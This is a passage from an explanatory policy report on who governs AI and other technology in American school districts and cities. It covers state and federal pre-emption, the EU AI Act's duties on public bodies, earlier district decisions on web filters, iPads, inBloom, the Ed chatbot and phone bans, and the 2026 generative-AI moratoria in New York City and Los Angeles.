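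Lockport's board had clearly made a difference by the test of influence used so far, since its schools had face recognition and most others did not, but the difference lasted less than a year. Local control also does not always mean caution. Lockport's board adopted a surveillance tool with state money, civil liberties groups and some parents objected, and the state imposed the restriction.

Texas has the broadest pre-emption clause of the laws discussed here. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149), which took effect on January 1, 2026, displaces any ordinance, resolution, rule or other regulation that a political subdivision adopts on the use of AI systems. The clause plainly covers city rules on how local businesses use AI. School districts are political subdivisions in Texas, so a literal reading would also void a school board's rules on chatbots in its own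 classrooms. But SB 1964, another Texas law passed the same year, requires local governments to adopt a code of ethics for the AI they buy and use. The text of HB 149 does not settle whether the clause covers an institution's rules for its own use of AI. The narrower reading, which covers only rules imposed on others, seems more likely, because it would be odd for the legislature to require local governance of AI in one law and forbid it in another.

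California's SB 53 places only narrow limits on local power over AI. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans, and it pre-empts local rules adopted since the start of 2025 only if they specifically concern how those developers manage catastrophic risk. Few city councils were about to regulate that risk, and cities and schools can still decide how they use AI themselves. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and a New York law with many of the same requirements takes effect a year later, according to EDUCAUSE's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws*.

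A state can take away much of a city's power over AI, as California has with robotaxis. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles licenses driverless cars, and its Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. The Vehicle Code generally bars cities from making their own rules on matters it covers. In August 2023 the commission voted 3 to 1 to let two companies, Cruise and Waymo, charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials objected, and the fire department said the cars had repeatedly interfered with its crews.

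In October another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. SB 915, a bill to give cities more power over robotaxis, failed in 2024. AB 1777, a weaker law, has let police officers issue notices of traffic violations by driverless cars since July 2026, but the state decides what to do about them.

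San Francisco could not license Waymo's cars on its streets, but as owner of its airport it could set conditions for using the airport. Waymo needed the airport's permission to pick up passengers there, and the city granted it in stages from 2025, beginning with tests.

### Federal pre-emption as of December 2026

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulated AI. The ban also covered "political subdivisions", which include cities and school districts. Senators shortened it to five years and then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted at least 200 state laws that the five-year version would have blocked, including rules on deepfakes and autonomous vehicles (cited in Bloomberg Law, *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption*, 2025). That November, House Republican leaders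 considered putting pre-emption of state AI laws in the annual defense bill (Alvarez, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, 2025). They dropped the plan in early December after opposition within their own party (Belanger, *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, 2025).

President Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome state laws and withhold certain broadband money from states that had them. It also directed other agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. An executive order cannot repeal a state law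 by itself, so this one's effect depends on lawsuits, money and pressure.

The order gives public purchasing limited protection. It asks advisers to draft a national law that would override conflicting state AI laws, but tells them not to propose overriding state government procurement and use of AI, child safety protections, or most rules on data centers. These exceptions bind only the people writing the proposal, not the litigation task force. The order also refers to state governments without mentioning cities or school districts, though the omission seems unintentional because local purchasing rests on state authority.

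The legislative framework that followed, the White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is more helpful to schools. According to a summary by the law firm ZwillGen, it would pre-empt rules on how companies develop AI but let states govern their own use of it, through procurement or in services such as law enforcement and public education. It would also leave in place zoning laws, laws against fraud, and laws that protect children and consumers, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*.

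Congress has considered at least two more drafts since then. The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A district's rule on classroom use would not obviously fall within that phrase. Leading members of both parties harshly criticized the draft, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026.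 The White House's proposals exempt public purchasing, but no federal statute on AI guarantees that exemption.

The administration has had some success without Congress. The Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered a motion to block it. By July 2026 the state had repealed the law, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). That month, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the FTC proposed a policy statement warning companies that altering a model's output to satisfy state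 laws might deceive consumers.

Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people has fared better so far. It took effect on August 1, 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on First Amendment grounds, and the Justice Department backed it (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed. The refusal rested mainly on xAI's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, so it is weak evidence that the law will survive. Neither lawsuit has established that federal law pre-empts state AI law in general.

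Local bodies are mostly bystanders in these disputes, but the outcomes could still hurt them. If a state protects its broadband funding by repealing its rules on vendors, districts there lose a legal protection and have to negotiate the same terms in their contracts.

### Duties on public bodies in Europe

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on public bodies that use AI, calling such users "deployers". The most demanding duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include software used in education to decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes or detect cheating in exams, and systems used in city services to help decide who gets public benefits. A chatbot that explains fractions would normally not be high-risk, but it could be if a school used it to grade.

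A Danish municipality using a high-risk system would have to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Before first use, public bodies also have to assess how most of these systems could affect people's fundamental rights. They have to register their use in an EU database and may not use a system if its provider has not registered it as required.

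These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027. Under the Act, public authorities' systems that are already on the market before the rules begin have until August 2030 to comply. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that infers emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons.

No general American law requires a school district to assess an AI system before using it, so a district that skips the assessment usually breaks no rule. A European municipality has less freedom to skip it, though it can still decide not to buy the system. It has to rely on the provider for much of the information it needs, and a small council could comply by filling in the forms without understanding the product.

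### Uniform rules or local ones?

Supporters of a national standard mostly worry about the cost of complying with many different laws. Trump argues in his executive order that fifty sets of state rules are especially hard on start-ups, and that some states are in effect regulating beyond their borders. Separate rules in thousands of cities would add to the compliance burden. Uniform rules can also protect people whose local government lacks the expertise or the will to protect them, and a child's privacy should arguably not depend on which district she lives in.

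Defenders of state and local power reply that Congress has repeatedly proposed to remove rules without agreeing on replacements. Belanger reported that critics of pre-emption also want states to be free to respond quickly as new risks appear. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, Jung (2026) argues that overriding state laws will take bipartisan compromise. Without that compromise, states have so far remained free to act, and more than one has used this freedom to restrict its own cities.

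The cost argument, like the objection about spillovers, is strong against local rules that make a company redesign its product but much weaker against a public body's decisions about its own use of AI. The White House's framework makes nearly the same distinction between developing AI and using it in public services, so people who disagree about pre-emption could still agree to leave these decisions to public bodies.

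Lockport gives some support to the case for state control, and San Francisco to the case for local control. In Lockport, a statewide rule protected students from a decision by their own board. In San Francisco, local officials had warned about driverless cars before a serious accident and the state commission had overruled them, although another state agency was the one that suspended Cruise. New York's decision on biometrics comes close to a compromise in which the state sets minimum protections and local bodies can exceed them. The ban on face recognition applies statewide, and districts can also reject fingerprint readers. The Texas clause rules out this compromise wherever it applies, because it cancels even local rules that are stricter than the state's.

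## What happened when school districts made earlier technology decisions?

School districts bought, refused and restricted technology long before chatbots, using the same powers over students, staff and spending that they now apply to AI. Five episodes since 2000 are documented well enough to show what districts decided and what companies and higher levels of government decided for them. The five are internet filters, a plan to give every student in Los Angeles an iPad, a shared student-data system called inBloom, a Los Angeles chatbot named Ed, and bans on phones in school.

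### Internet filters

Congress made school filtering nearly universal. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 (CIPA) requires schools that accept federal discounts on internet service to certify that they block pictures that are obscene, child pornography or harmful to minors. Schools must also hold a public hearing or meeting before adopting an internet safety policy, according to *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA)*, a guide from the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees the discounts.

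Local bodies decide what to restrict beyond this minimum. In 2011 the commission considered the case of a school that an audit had faulted for letting students open Facebook and MySpace. The commission ruled that neither site was in itself harmful to minors, and that school and library authorities should judge what else to keep from minors (Federal Register, 2011).

School districts share decisions about which websites to block with software companies. The company sorts the web into categories and the district picks which ones to block, often without knowing which sites each contains, because the companies treat their lists as trade secrets. The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024) drew on records from 16 districts in 11 states, whose filters logged more than 1.9 billion blocks in a month. Many of these blocks stopped only an ad or image on a page. Games and social media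 were the most-blocked categories. Pornography and nudity were not among the ten most-blocked categories in any district that supplied category data.

A district's choice of which website categories to block changes what students can read. Seattle's filter, made by Securly, has a "sexual content" category that contains sexual-health and LGBTQ+ advocacy sites, while pornography is in a different category. The Markup's *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* (2024) reported that Seattle leaves the "sexual content" category open. Rockwood, a district near St. Louis, blocks the similar "human sexuality" category in its filter, ContentKeeper. Its middle schoolers therefore cannot reach the Trevor Project, a suicide-prevention service for LGBTQ+ young people, though its high school students can because someone asked the district to unblock it. But the company put the Trevor Project in the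 same category as dating sites, so a district that wants to block dating sites and allow the Trevor Project has to find the exceptions itself.

Few districts find many pages that their web filters have wrongly blocked. The best evidence comes from *PFLAG v. Camdenton R-III School District* (2012), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri against a district that used a free list called URL Blacklist. The judge noted that the list's creator worked under the pseudonym "Dr. Guardian" from a small house in the British countryside. The list determined what students could see until somebody asked for a change. Over five or six years, the district received about 2,000 requests to unblock sites and granted about 80% of them. The list had therefore repeatedly blocked pages that the district itself thought acceptable, and the count leaves out students who gave up without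 asking.

The list did its main job poorly, missing more than 30% of 500 sexually explicit sites in a test, while a rival product built for schools missed 3.2%. It also blocked 41 sites supportive of gay and transgender people that none of five school filters blocked. Camdenton could have switched to any of those filters, but chose to keep its list after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had warned it twice. The judge took this as evidence of intent to discriminate and granted an injunction.

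A court had to correct Camdenton's local decision about its filter. In Katy, Texas, the school board made the correction itself. A student, Cameron Samuels, filed a grievance, and when administrators rejected it, the board overruled them and opened the whole "human sexuality" category to high schoolers. The widest change came from outside any district. After the ACLU began a national campaign in 2011, two filter companies, iboss and Lightspeed, removed their LGBTQ+ categories. Lightspeed says it serves 28,000 schools.

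Districts did not learn much from one another, although Elinor Ostrom hoped that local institutions would copy good practice. Rockwood was repeating what a court had stopped Camdenton, about 150 miles away, from doing. Rockwood's chief information officer told The Markup that he had not heard of the case.

The Markup's sample tilts towards restrictive places because it began with the 15 districts that had banned the most library books, so it is better evidence of how filters work than of how strict the average district is. For a national picture, The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is 'More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* (2025) reports a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology. About 70% of teachers and students said filters get in the way of schoolwork, and three-quarters of teachers said students use workarounds. Filters clearly change what happens on a school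 laptop, but they have much less effect on what a determined teenager can see.

### Los Angeles and the iPads

In 2013 the Los Angeles school board unanimously approved a $50 million first phase of a plan to give every student, teacher and administrator a tablet. The full plan, for 650,000 iPads, would have cost $1.3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). MacRumors' *L.A. School District Officially Ends $1.3 Billion iPad Initiative* (2014) lists $500 million of this for the tablets and their digital courses and $800 million for staff, faster internet and other expenses. The district chose the device, the scale and the pace. Apple supplied the tablets, and the publisher Pearson supplied courses to be preloaded on them.

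Within a week of the first tablet deliveries in Los Angeles, hundreds of high school students disabled the software that managed the devices and got past the content filter (Education Week, 2014). The digital courses were a bigger problem. *Pearson to Pay L.A. Schools $6.5 Million Over Botched Digital Curriculum* (Herold, 2015) reported that the district had bought them and put them into schools when they were far from complete.

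Los Angeles Unified Superintendent John Deasy stopped using the district's Apple contract in August 2014, when 52 schools had tablets (Schaffhauser, 2014, *Los Angeles Unified Cancels iPad Contract*). That December, the FBI took 20 boxes of documents about the bidding, and a day later Deasy's successor, Ramon Cortines, canceled the contract. Federal prosecutors closed the case in 2017 without charging anyone.

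The Los Angeles school district got little of its money back. *L.A. Demands Refund for iPad-Based Curricula* (Molnar, 2015) reports that by April 2015 the district had paid Apple almost $73.7 million for 120,400 iPads loaded with Pearson courses. *L.A. Mulls Proposed Settlement With Apple, Lenovo Over Troubled Tech Project* (Cavanagh, 2015) describes a tentative deal that September in which Apple would pay $4.2 million and the computer maker Lenovo would give a $2.2 million credit. In October the district announced a settlement for almost the same total, $6.45 million, or less than 9% of what it had paid Apple, and described it as reimbursement from Pearson.

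Margolin, Heppen and colleagues (2015) visited 11 schools and watched 85 lessons for *Evaluation of LAUSD's Instructional Technology Initiative*, an outside evaluation of the district's tablet program. Teachers mostly used the technology to show something to the whole class, such as an assignment on a screen, which does not require a tablet for each child. Students searched the internet in 40% of the classrooms and did interactive work in about a third. Pearson's courses got little use. The evaluators did not measure effects on learning because the program kept changing.

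The district caused much of this itself. No school completed the district's planning course for the devices, because nobody had told schools it was required. Training for the new national curriculum standards did not cover the tablets, which were supposed to support those standards. A US Education Department review reported by LA School Report found no district technology plan, goals or measures of success.

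Los Angeles is the country's second-largest school system, but even a buyer that large accepted an unfinished product. The district bought before it could judge the courses, so it did not meet the condition that polycentric theory sets for contracting out. It did keep the power to stop. The 120,000 iPads and 18,000 laptops it had bought by early 2015 also allowed schools to give the new online tests that California required, according to Schaffhauser (2015), in *Los Angeles Unified Reverses 1-to-1 Direction*.

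### inBloom

inBloom was a nonprofit that planned to bring together student records from separate school systems so that teachers and software could fit lessons to each child. It went public in February 2013 with $100 million in grants from the Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation, and with nine partner states that had more than 11 million students. By the following January six of the nine had left, as Kamisar (2014), in *InBloom Sputters Amid Concerns About Privacy of Student Data*, reported.

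inBloom's partners were states, so districts had a smaller role. In Colorado, the school board of Jefferson County, the state's pilot district, voted to withdraw in November 2013. New York had the loudest opposition and stayed longest. Campus Technology's *Autopsy for the Failure That Was inBloom* (2017) attributes the state's exit to a widely publicized lawsuit over data sharing, even though a court eventually dismissed the suit. The state legislature also barred the education department from giving student data to inBloom, and within weeks the nonprofit had stopped operating.

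People who studied inBloom's collapse and people who helped cause it disagree about why it happened. The main history is *The Legacy of inBloom* (Bulger, McCormick and Pitcan, 2017), written for the research institute Data & Society. According to a summary by Student Privacy Compass, it blames the public's low tolerance for risk and uncertainty, and inBloom's failure to explain its benefits and win over parents and schools. Leonie Haimson, a New York parent who campaigned against inBloom, told Education Week (2017) that this account rests on false suppositions that make parents look irrational. She wants evidence that sharing data on this scale improves learning before anyone does it. Haimson has the stronger argument on one point, because if inBloom had no clear account of its benefits, as Bulger herself says, a parent who declined the risk was being sensible.

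The refusal led state legislators to introduce more than 400 bills on student data and education companies to sign a privacy pledge. Its effect on the data itself is less clear. Bulger argued that most education platforms in use in 2017 would fail the checklist that critics had applied to inBloom. Schools kept sending student information to those companies under many separate agreements, each of which drew less attention than one national database. This resembles the leakage that Elinor Ostrom described.

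### The chatbot called Ed

Los Angeles tried again in March 2024, this time with a product built for the district. Ed, a chatbot depicted as a sun, was meant to guide students through their work and parents through the school system. The district hired AllHere, a Boston startup, to build it for up to $6 million over five years, according to Education Week (2024). Superintendent Alberto Carvalho called Ed a "game changer".

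The Los Angeles Times article *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (2024) reported that by early July AllHere had furloughed most of its employees and the district had switched off the chatbot. Later that month, the Los Angeles Times (2024) struggled to find any student or teacher who had used the wider system that included Ed, and most schools did not have it. The district told LAist that it had stopped payment on a pending invoice, so it presumably spent less than the $6 million. Even the full amount would have been less than 0.5% of the planned cost of the iPads.

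AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. Two months later, federal prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Founder of company that created LAUSD chatbot charged with fraud* (2024). The indictment accuses her of deceiving investors, so it does not establish that AllHere cheated the district. An AllHere whistleblower had separately raised concerns about how the company handled student data.

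In February 2026 the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office. Sources tied the search to the AllHere contract. He denied wrongdoing through his lawyers, and prosecutors had not charged him by June, Education Week (2026) reported. He resigned that month, according to MyNewsLA's *Alberto Carvalho Resigns as LAUSD Superintendent Amidst Investigation* (2026).

Los Angeles avoided a large company's default settings by commissioning Ed, but the project then depended on the survival of one small firm. Lakewood could have replaced the county as its police supplier, but nobody else was ready to run Ed. A district that buys from a very large company has less say over the product but can be more confident that it will still be available the next school year.

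### Phone bans

Districts have no seller to deal with when they restrict phones, because students bring their own. Los Angeles's board voted for an all-day ban in June 2024, the same summer Ed went offline and a few months before California passed a law requiring every district to limit phones. Florida was the first state to act, with a May 2023 law that banned phones during lessons and let districts go further. A 2025 law extended the ban to the whole day in elementary and middle schools, as Figlio and Özek (2026) describe. By October 2025, 26 states had some limit on phones, and two-thirds of principals in a RAND survey said their school had an all-day ban, according to Chalkbeat's *A new study confirms a hunch* (2025).

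Most school cellphone bans came before the evidence on whether they work. *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) examined one of the ten largest US districts, in Florida, which had adopted a stricter rule than the state's. The ban covered every school in the district, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, the study used data on phone activity in each school building before the ban to compare schools where students had used phones heavily with schools where they had used them little. If the ban matters, the heavy-use schools should change more. For example, if scores rose by three points in heavy-use schools and one point in light-use schools, the estimated effect of the ban would be two points.

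This estimate assumes that the two groups of schools would otherwise have changed at the same rate. It probably understates the full effect, because students in light-use schools lost access to their phones too.

Test scores improved significantly in the second year of a school cell phone ban. A chart in *School Cell Phone Bans and Student Achievement*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, shows estimates of about 0.5 to 1 percentile points before the ban, 1 to 1.3 in its first year, and roughly 2.5 and then nearly 4 in the second and third test periods of its second year, 2024–25. Since the estimates were already above zero before the ban, the final gain is closer to three points than four, enough to lift a student from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. Unexcused absences also fell, which Figlio and Özek think may account for much of the improvement.

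The ban also had a drawback in its first year, when suspensions rose, disproportionately among Black students. The records don't show whether this was because Black students broke the rule more often or because staff enforced it more strictly against them. Figlio described "a rocky start" to The Hechinger Report, which reported that suspensions, including those of Black students, had returned to their earlier level a year later. A district that judged its ban after one year would have seen more suspensions and almost no academic gain.

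The state's ban and the district's stricter one applied together, so the study's estimates cannot separate the effect of the district's extra hours from the effect of what Florida already required. Pineapple Report's *Florida Study* notes that a newer paper, released in May 2026, uses nationwide data from Yondr, a company that makes lockable phone pouches. But Yondr has a commercial interest in phone bans, and the data come from schools willing to lock phones away, so they are more informative about strict enforcement than about a rule that exists only in a student handbook.

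States have been catching up with the districts that acted early. Each time a state raises its minimum, a strict district's rule makes less difference to its students. The early districts may have influenced legislators by showing that a ban was workable, but any such influence is hard to trace.

### Are districts better at refusing than at buying?

Set side by side, the episodes suggest that they are.

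| Technology | What districts decided | What others decided | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet filters | Which categories to block | Congress required filtering; companies filled the categories | Large differences between districts in what students can open |
| iPads | Device, scale and pace | Apple and Pearson built the product; California moved its tests online | Devices for state tests; little use of Pearson's courses |
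| inBloom | Little, though at least one board voted to leave | States joined and then left | The closure and new privacy laws |
| Ed | To commission a custom chatbot | AllHere's collapse ended the service | No working chatbot |
| Phone bans | Whether to ban phones, and for how much of the day | States set minimums and later raised them | Higher scores after two years in one Florida district |

The two large purchases failed, while the phone ban did what its supporters hoped. This may be because teachers and principals can enforce a phone rule themselves and can see whether it is working by looking around the room. A purchase also requires a company that delivers and stays in business, and teachers who change how they teach.

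But people hold phone bans to a lower standard than the Los Angeles iPad program. A ban succeeds if the phones disappear, even if scores don't rise, whereas people expected the iPads to transform teaching. If Los Angeles had promised only to equip its schools for online tests, its program would look expensive and partly successful.

Restrictions have also had failures. Most teachers say students get around filters, and Los Angeles students got around the one on their iPads within days. Camdenton's filter let through nearly a third of the explicit sites in the court's test and blocked advice that students had a right to read. Districts also buy filters, so the distinction between buying and refusing technology is less clear than it appears in the table.

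The choice of cases distorts the comparison further. Both failed purchases come from Los Angeles, a huge district that reporters watch closely, and both involved the FBI. A district that buys a reading program which works adequately for eight years does not make the news. Suppose districts make 1,000 purchases and 1,000 restrictions, and 10% of each fail. Reporters cover 30% of the failed purchases, because money has gone missing or a contract looks suspicious, but only 5% of the failed restrictions and 1% of all the successes. Someone counting news stories would find that 77% of purchases failed (30 of 39) but only 36% of restrictions (5 of 14), even though the true rate is 10% for both.

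These numbers are invented, and real coverage may be less lopsided. Even so, the five episodes cannot establish that districts are worse at buying technology than at limiting it. They are better evidence of when each kind of decision fails. Purchases failed when the district could not judge the product or replace the supplier. Restrictions failed when students had another device or when the company defined the category being restricted. Both kinds of problem arise with chatbots, since districts usually buy them from a company and students can also use them at home. This applies to Los Angeles's latest decision, a moratorium on student use of generative AI for this school year, which *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reported.

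A fairer test would list every technology contract and restriction that a random sample of districts adopted in one year, then check three years later which were still in force and in use. Researchers would need the districts' cooperation. When The Markup asked 26 districts for their filtering records, ten provided none, and nine of those ten said that releasing the records would endanger cybersecurity.

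## What AI rules have school districts adopted, and do they reach the classroom?

The Los Angeles school district banned ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release. New York City blocked the chatbot on school devices and networks the next month, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland, California, soon followed. New York's ban lasted about four months. By May 2023 the schools chancellor, David Banks, was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT. In August, Superintendent Alberto Carvalho said Los Angeles was looking into a more permissive policy (Mills Rodrigo 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

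These first bans covered only equipment and networks the districts controlled, so students could keep using ChatGPT on their phones and at home. The districts lifted the bans too soon for anyone to learn much about whether they had changed how students worked. In September 2026 both districts restricted generative AI again, this time after organized groups of parents and teachers demanded it.

### The range of rules

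Some districts issue guidance before opening up access to AI. Charleston County wrote its policy before choosing a tool for teachers. It is training teachers first and expects them to pass on what they learn to students. Deputy superintendent Luke Clamp said in Tech Policy Press' *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K12 School Year* that guidelines let the whole school system work toward a common goal. In Beverly Hills, California, the school board voted unanimously in July 2026 for a grade-by-grade framework that limits screen time for younger students and expands AI instruction for older ones, according to MyNewsLA's *Beverly Hills Schools Approve AI, Tech Framework* (2026).

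A second approach leaves the decision to teachers. In March 2026, New York City published preliminary guidance that sorted AI uses into red, yellow and green categories. *NYC schools get AI guidance using 'red light, green light' model* (Gould, 2026) reports that assigning grades with AI was red, research was yellow and translation was green. Almost all student use was yellow, so each teacher would decide.

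Other districts allow only approved tools. Until this year Los Angeles let students aged 13 and over use approved generative AI tools once they had completed lessons in digital citizenship and reviewed the district's rules on responsible use, according to K-12 Dive's *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (2026). Chicago's list of approved software works in a similar way.

The strictest policies are bans and moratoria. The country's two largest school districts and smaller ones in five other states, including Minnesota and Texas, restrict ChatGPT and similar chatbots, though some let students use approved products under teacher supervision (Stateline, *The country's two largest school districts have restricted AI for students*, 2026). *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) reports that public concern has grown while districts ask for more resources to introduce AI safely.

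The best attempt to count these approaches is *The National AI Policy Landscape in K–12 Education* (Britten, 2026), which sorts the published rules of 122 districts, charter schools and individual schools in 38 states into five levels.

| Level | Typical rule | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Promotes AI; open access for students and staff | 4 | 3.3% |
| 2 | Formal framework with approved uses and training | 34 | 27.9% |
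| 3 | Students may use AI when the teacher authorizes it | 54 | 44.3% |
| 4 | Tight limits, often vetted tools only; focus on cheating | 21 | 17.2% |
| 5 | No authorized student use | 9 | 7.4% |

Teacher discretion is the most common rule in this sample, and outright prohibition is rare. Britten's summary says nearly 30% of organizations restrict or prohibit AI, but the levels for those rules, 4 and 5, add up to 24.6%. Those two levels contain 30 organizations, so the 30% may be a count misreported as a percentage.

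The sample isn't representative, and because it includes only published rules, it cannot show how many districts have none. Levels 3 and 4 both include rules that allow AI only with a teacher's permission, so two readers could reasonably put the same student handbook in different levels. The state averages deserve even less weight, because 122 organizations across 38 states is only about three per state. Texas averages 5.0, meaning every Texas organization in the sample prohibits AI, but the state has more than a thousand districts.

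### New York City's moratorium

New York's traffic-light rules lasted less time than its ChatGPT ban. The AI Moratorium Coalition, a group of teachers, students and parents formed in fall 2025, was already pressing for a two-year halt. Leonie Haimson, who had campaigned against inBloom a decade earlier, had organized a petition titled *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*. It asked the city to stop signing contracts for AI products and to pause those already in use, including AI embedded in curricula.

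In June 2026, 29 of the 51 City Council members asked for an immediate pause, according to a report on ArcaMax. The new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the March draft had "missed the mark". In July the city told principals to stop buying software until it had a new policy, according to Taitt's *No AI until high school*. Michael Mulgrew, president of the teachers' union, called AI "a very dangerous thing" and wanted schools to avoid new products until someone had vetted them.

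Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels announced the moratorium on September 2, eight days before classes began. Unlike most American districts, New York City's has no independent elected board to make such a decision, because the mayor controls the schools and appoints the chancellor. The moratorium bars generative AI tools that students use themselves, from programs for two-year-olds through eighth grade. It covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the system's enrollment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026).

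Mamdani's main argument was that he had yet to see a study, apart from company-sponsored research, showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students. He also compared AI to a stove, which a six-year-old is too young to use safely (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference*, 2026). A lack of evidence is a fair reason to wait, especially with young children, but it doesn't show that a supervised AI reading tutor does harm. Waiting only helps if someone uses the year to study how these tools affect students.

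Under New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, the AI rules do not apply to assistive technology in the plan of a student with a disability, and students learning English keep access to tools they need. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) gives the examples of eye-tracking software that helps students with cerebral palsy type and a city-built app that helps English learners talk with their teachers. Teachers may still use approved AI to plan lessons and draft messages, but not to grade work, monitor behavior or decide whether a student moves up a grade.

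The rules for high schools are stricter than most headlines suggested. The city approved five pilot programs for ordinary classes and capped them at 50,000 students, about 17% of those in high school. A student may join only one pilot, and the time limits are short:

| Pilot | Purpose | Expected use per student |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Close reading and evidence in English | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Step-by-step coaching in math | 20 minutes a week |
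| Brisk Teaching | Practice on texts or videos the teacher picks | 20 to 40 minutes a week |
| Playlab | Small AI applications for particular assignments | 45 minutes a week, on two assignments a term |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | A semester project on a community problem | One period a week |

Some other students will use AI in career programs such as computer science. The rest, probably a large majority of high schoolers, will get two 45-minute lessons a year about AI. In every grade, the city also bans companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, and blocks ChatGPT and Claude, according to Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, an analysis for the civic technology group BetaNYC. In practice, a typical New York tenth grader is nearly as restricted at school as a seventh grader.

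The moratorium runs for the 2026–27 school year. The Technology in Schools Coalition, a panel that includes students, parents, educators, officials and outside experts, is due to recommend in April 2027 what should follow.

### How New York puts the rule into effect

The city's strongest tool is its own contracts. Officials announced that they were disabling AI features in 38 products with citywide contracts, and that the city would stop using any product whose AI the company could not switch off. They did not publish the list, but they named Amira, a reading tutor that 222 schools use, and the digital reading curriculum from Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, the publisher whose grading tool San Diego's board had approved without discussion. A spokesperson for the publisher said that its elementary reading program, Into Reading, contains no student-facing AI. Either the program had no such AI to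 disable, or the city and the publisher define "student-facing AI" differently. Chalkbeat found it unclear how officials would determine that a product was free of AI.

Smaller purchases are harder to control. Principals in New York City can buy directly from a vendor below a certain amount, and the city's technology, legal and contracts staff now give any new request under $25,000 an extra review. That review doesn't cover software schools have already bought. The city has promised to re-examine every tool and bar those that aren't essential to learning, but its existing review process checks only privacy and security. New York City Public Schools has committed to building the capacity to judge bias and instructional effectiveness, which it will need before it can apply that standard.

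Mamdani acknowledged that teachers, principals and superintendents would do much of the enforcement. Mulgrew worried that individual educators would have to work out "after the fact" whether what they use is allowed. Victor Lee of Stanford doubts that any district can switch off generative AI entirely. He thinks districts that announce a ban mostly mean turning off chatbots and tools that write essays or solve math problems, and he told Klein to expect odd cases that the policy's writers never considered.

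City officials also admitted having little hard data on how much AI the city's 1,600 schools were using, and they declined to release a survey that asked the schools. Without a baseline for what students were doing before, the city can't measure the difference between a vendor's default and a district's rule. Next April's report can describe the year but will struggle to show what the moratorium changed.

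### Los Angeles's moratorium

Los Angeles's moratorium is broader, and the district adopted it with much less ceremony. On the day of New York's announcement, senior administrators told the first meeting of a school board committee on AI that no student could now access generative AI on district devices. The board members present were surprised. Kelly Gonez had thought the previous year's rules for students over 13 were still in force. Nick Melvoin did not object to the restriction but was uncomfortable that it "didn't really come from the board", Blume reported. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium thanked the district for adopting one.

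The Los Angeles administrators had acted on their own authority, in the spirit of a unanimous board vote in June to limit screen time. A board would normally decide whether any student may use a chatbot, and staff can lift a restriction they imposed themselves. But the Los Angeles restriction had the advantage over New York's of already being enforced. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reports that software was blocking AI tools on students' laptops and tablets before the rule came to the board. New York announced its rule at a press conference while it was still working out which products the rule covered.

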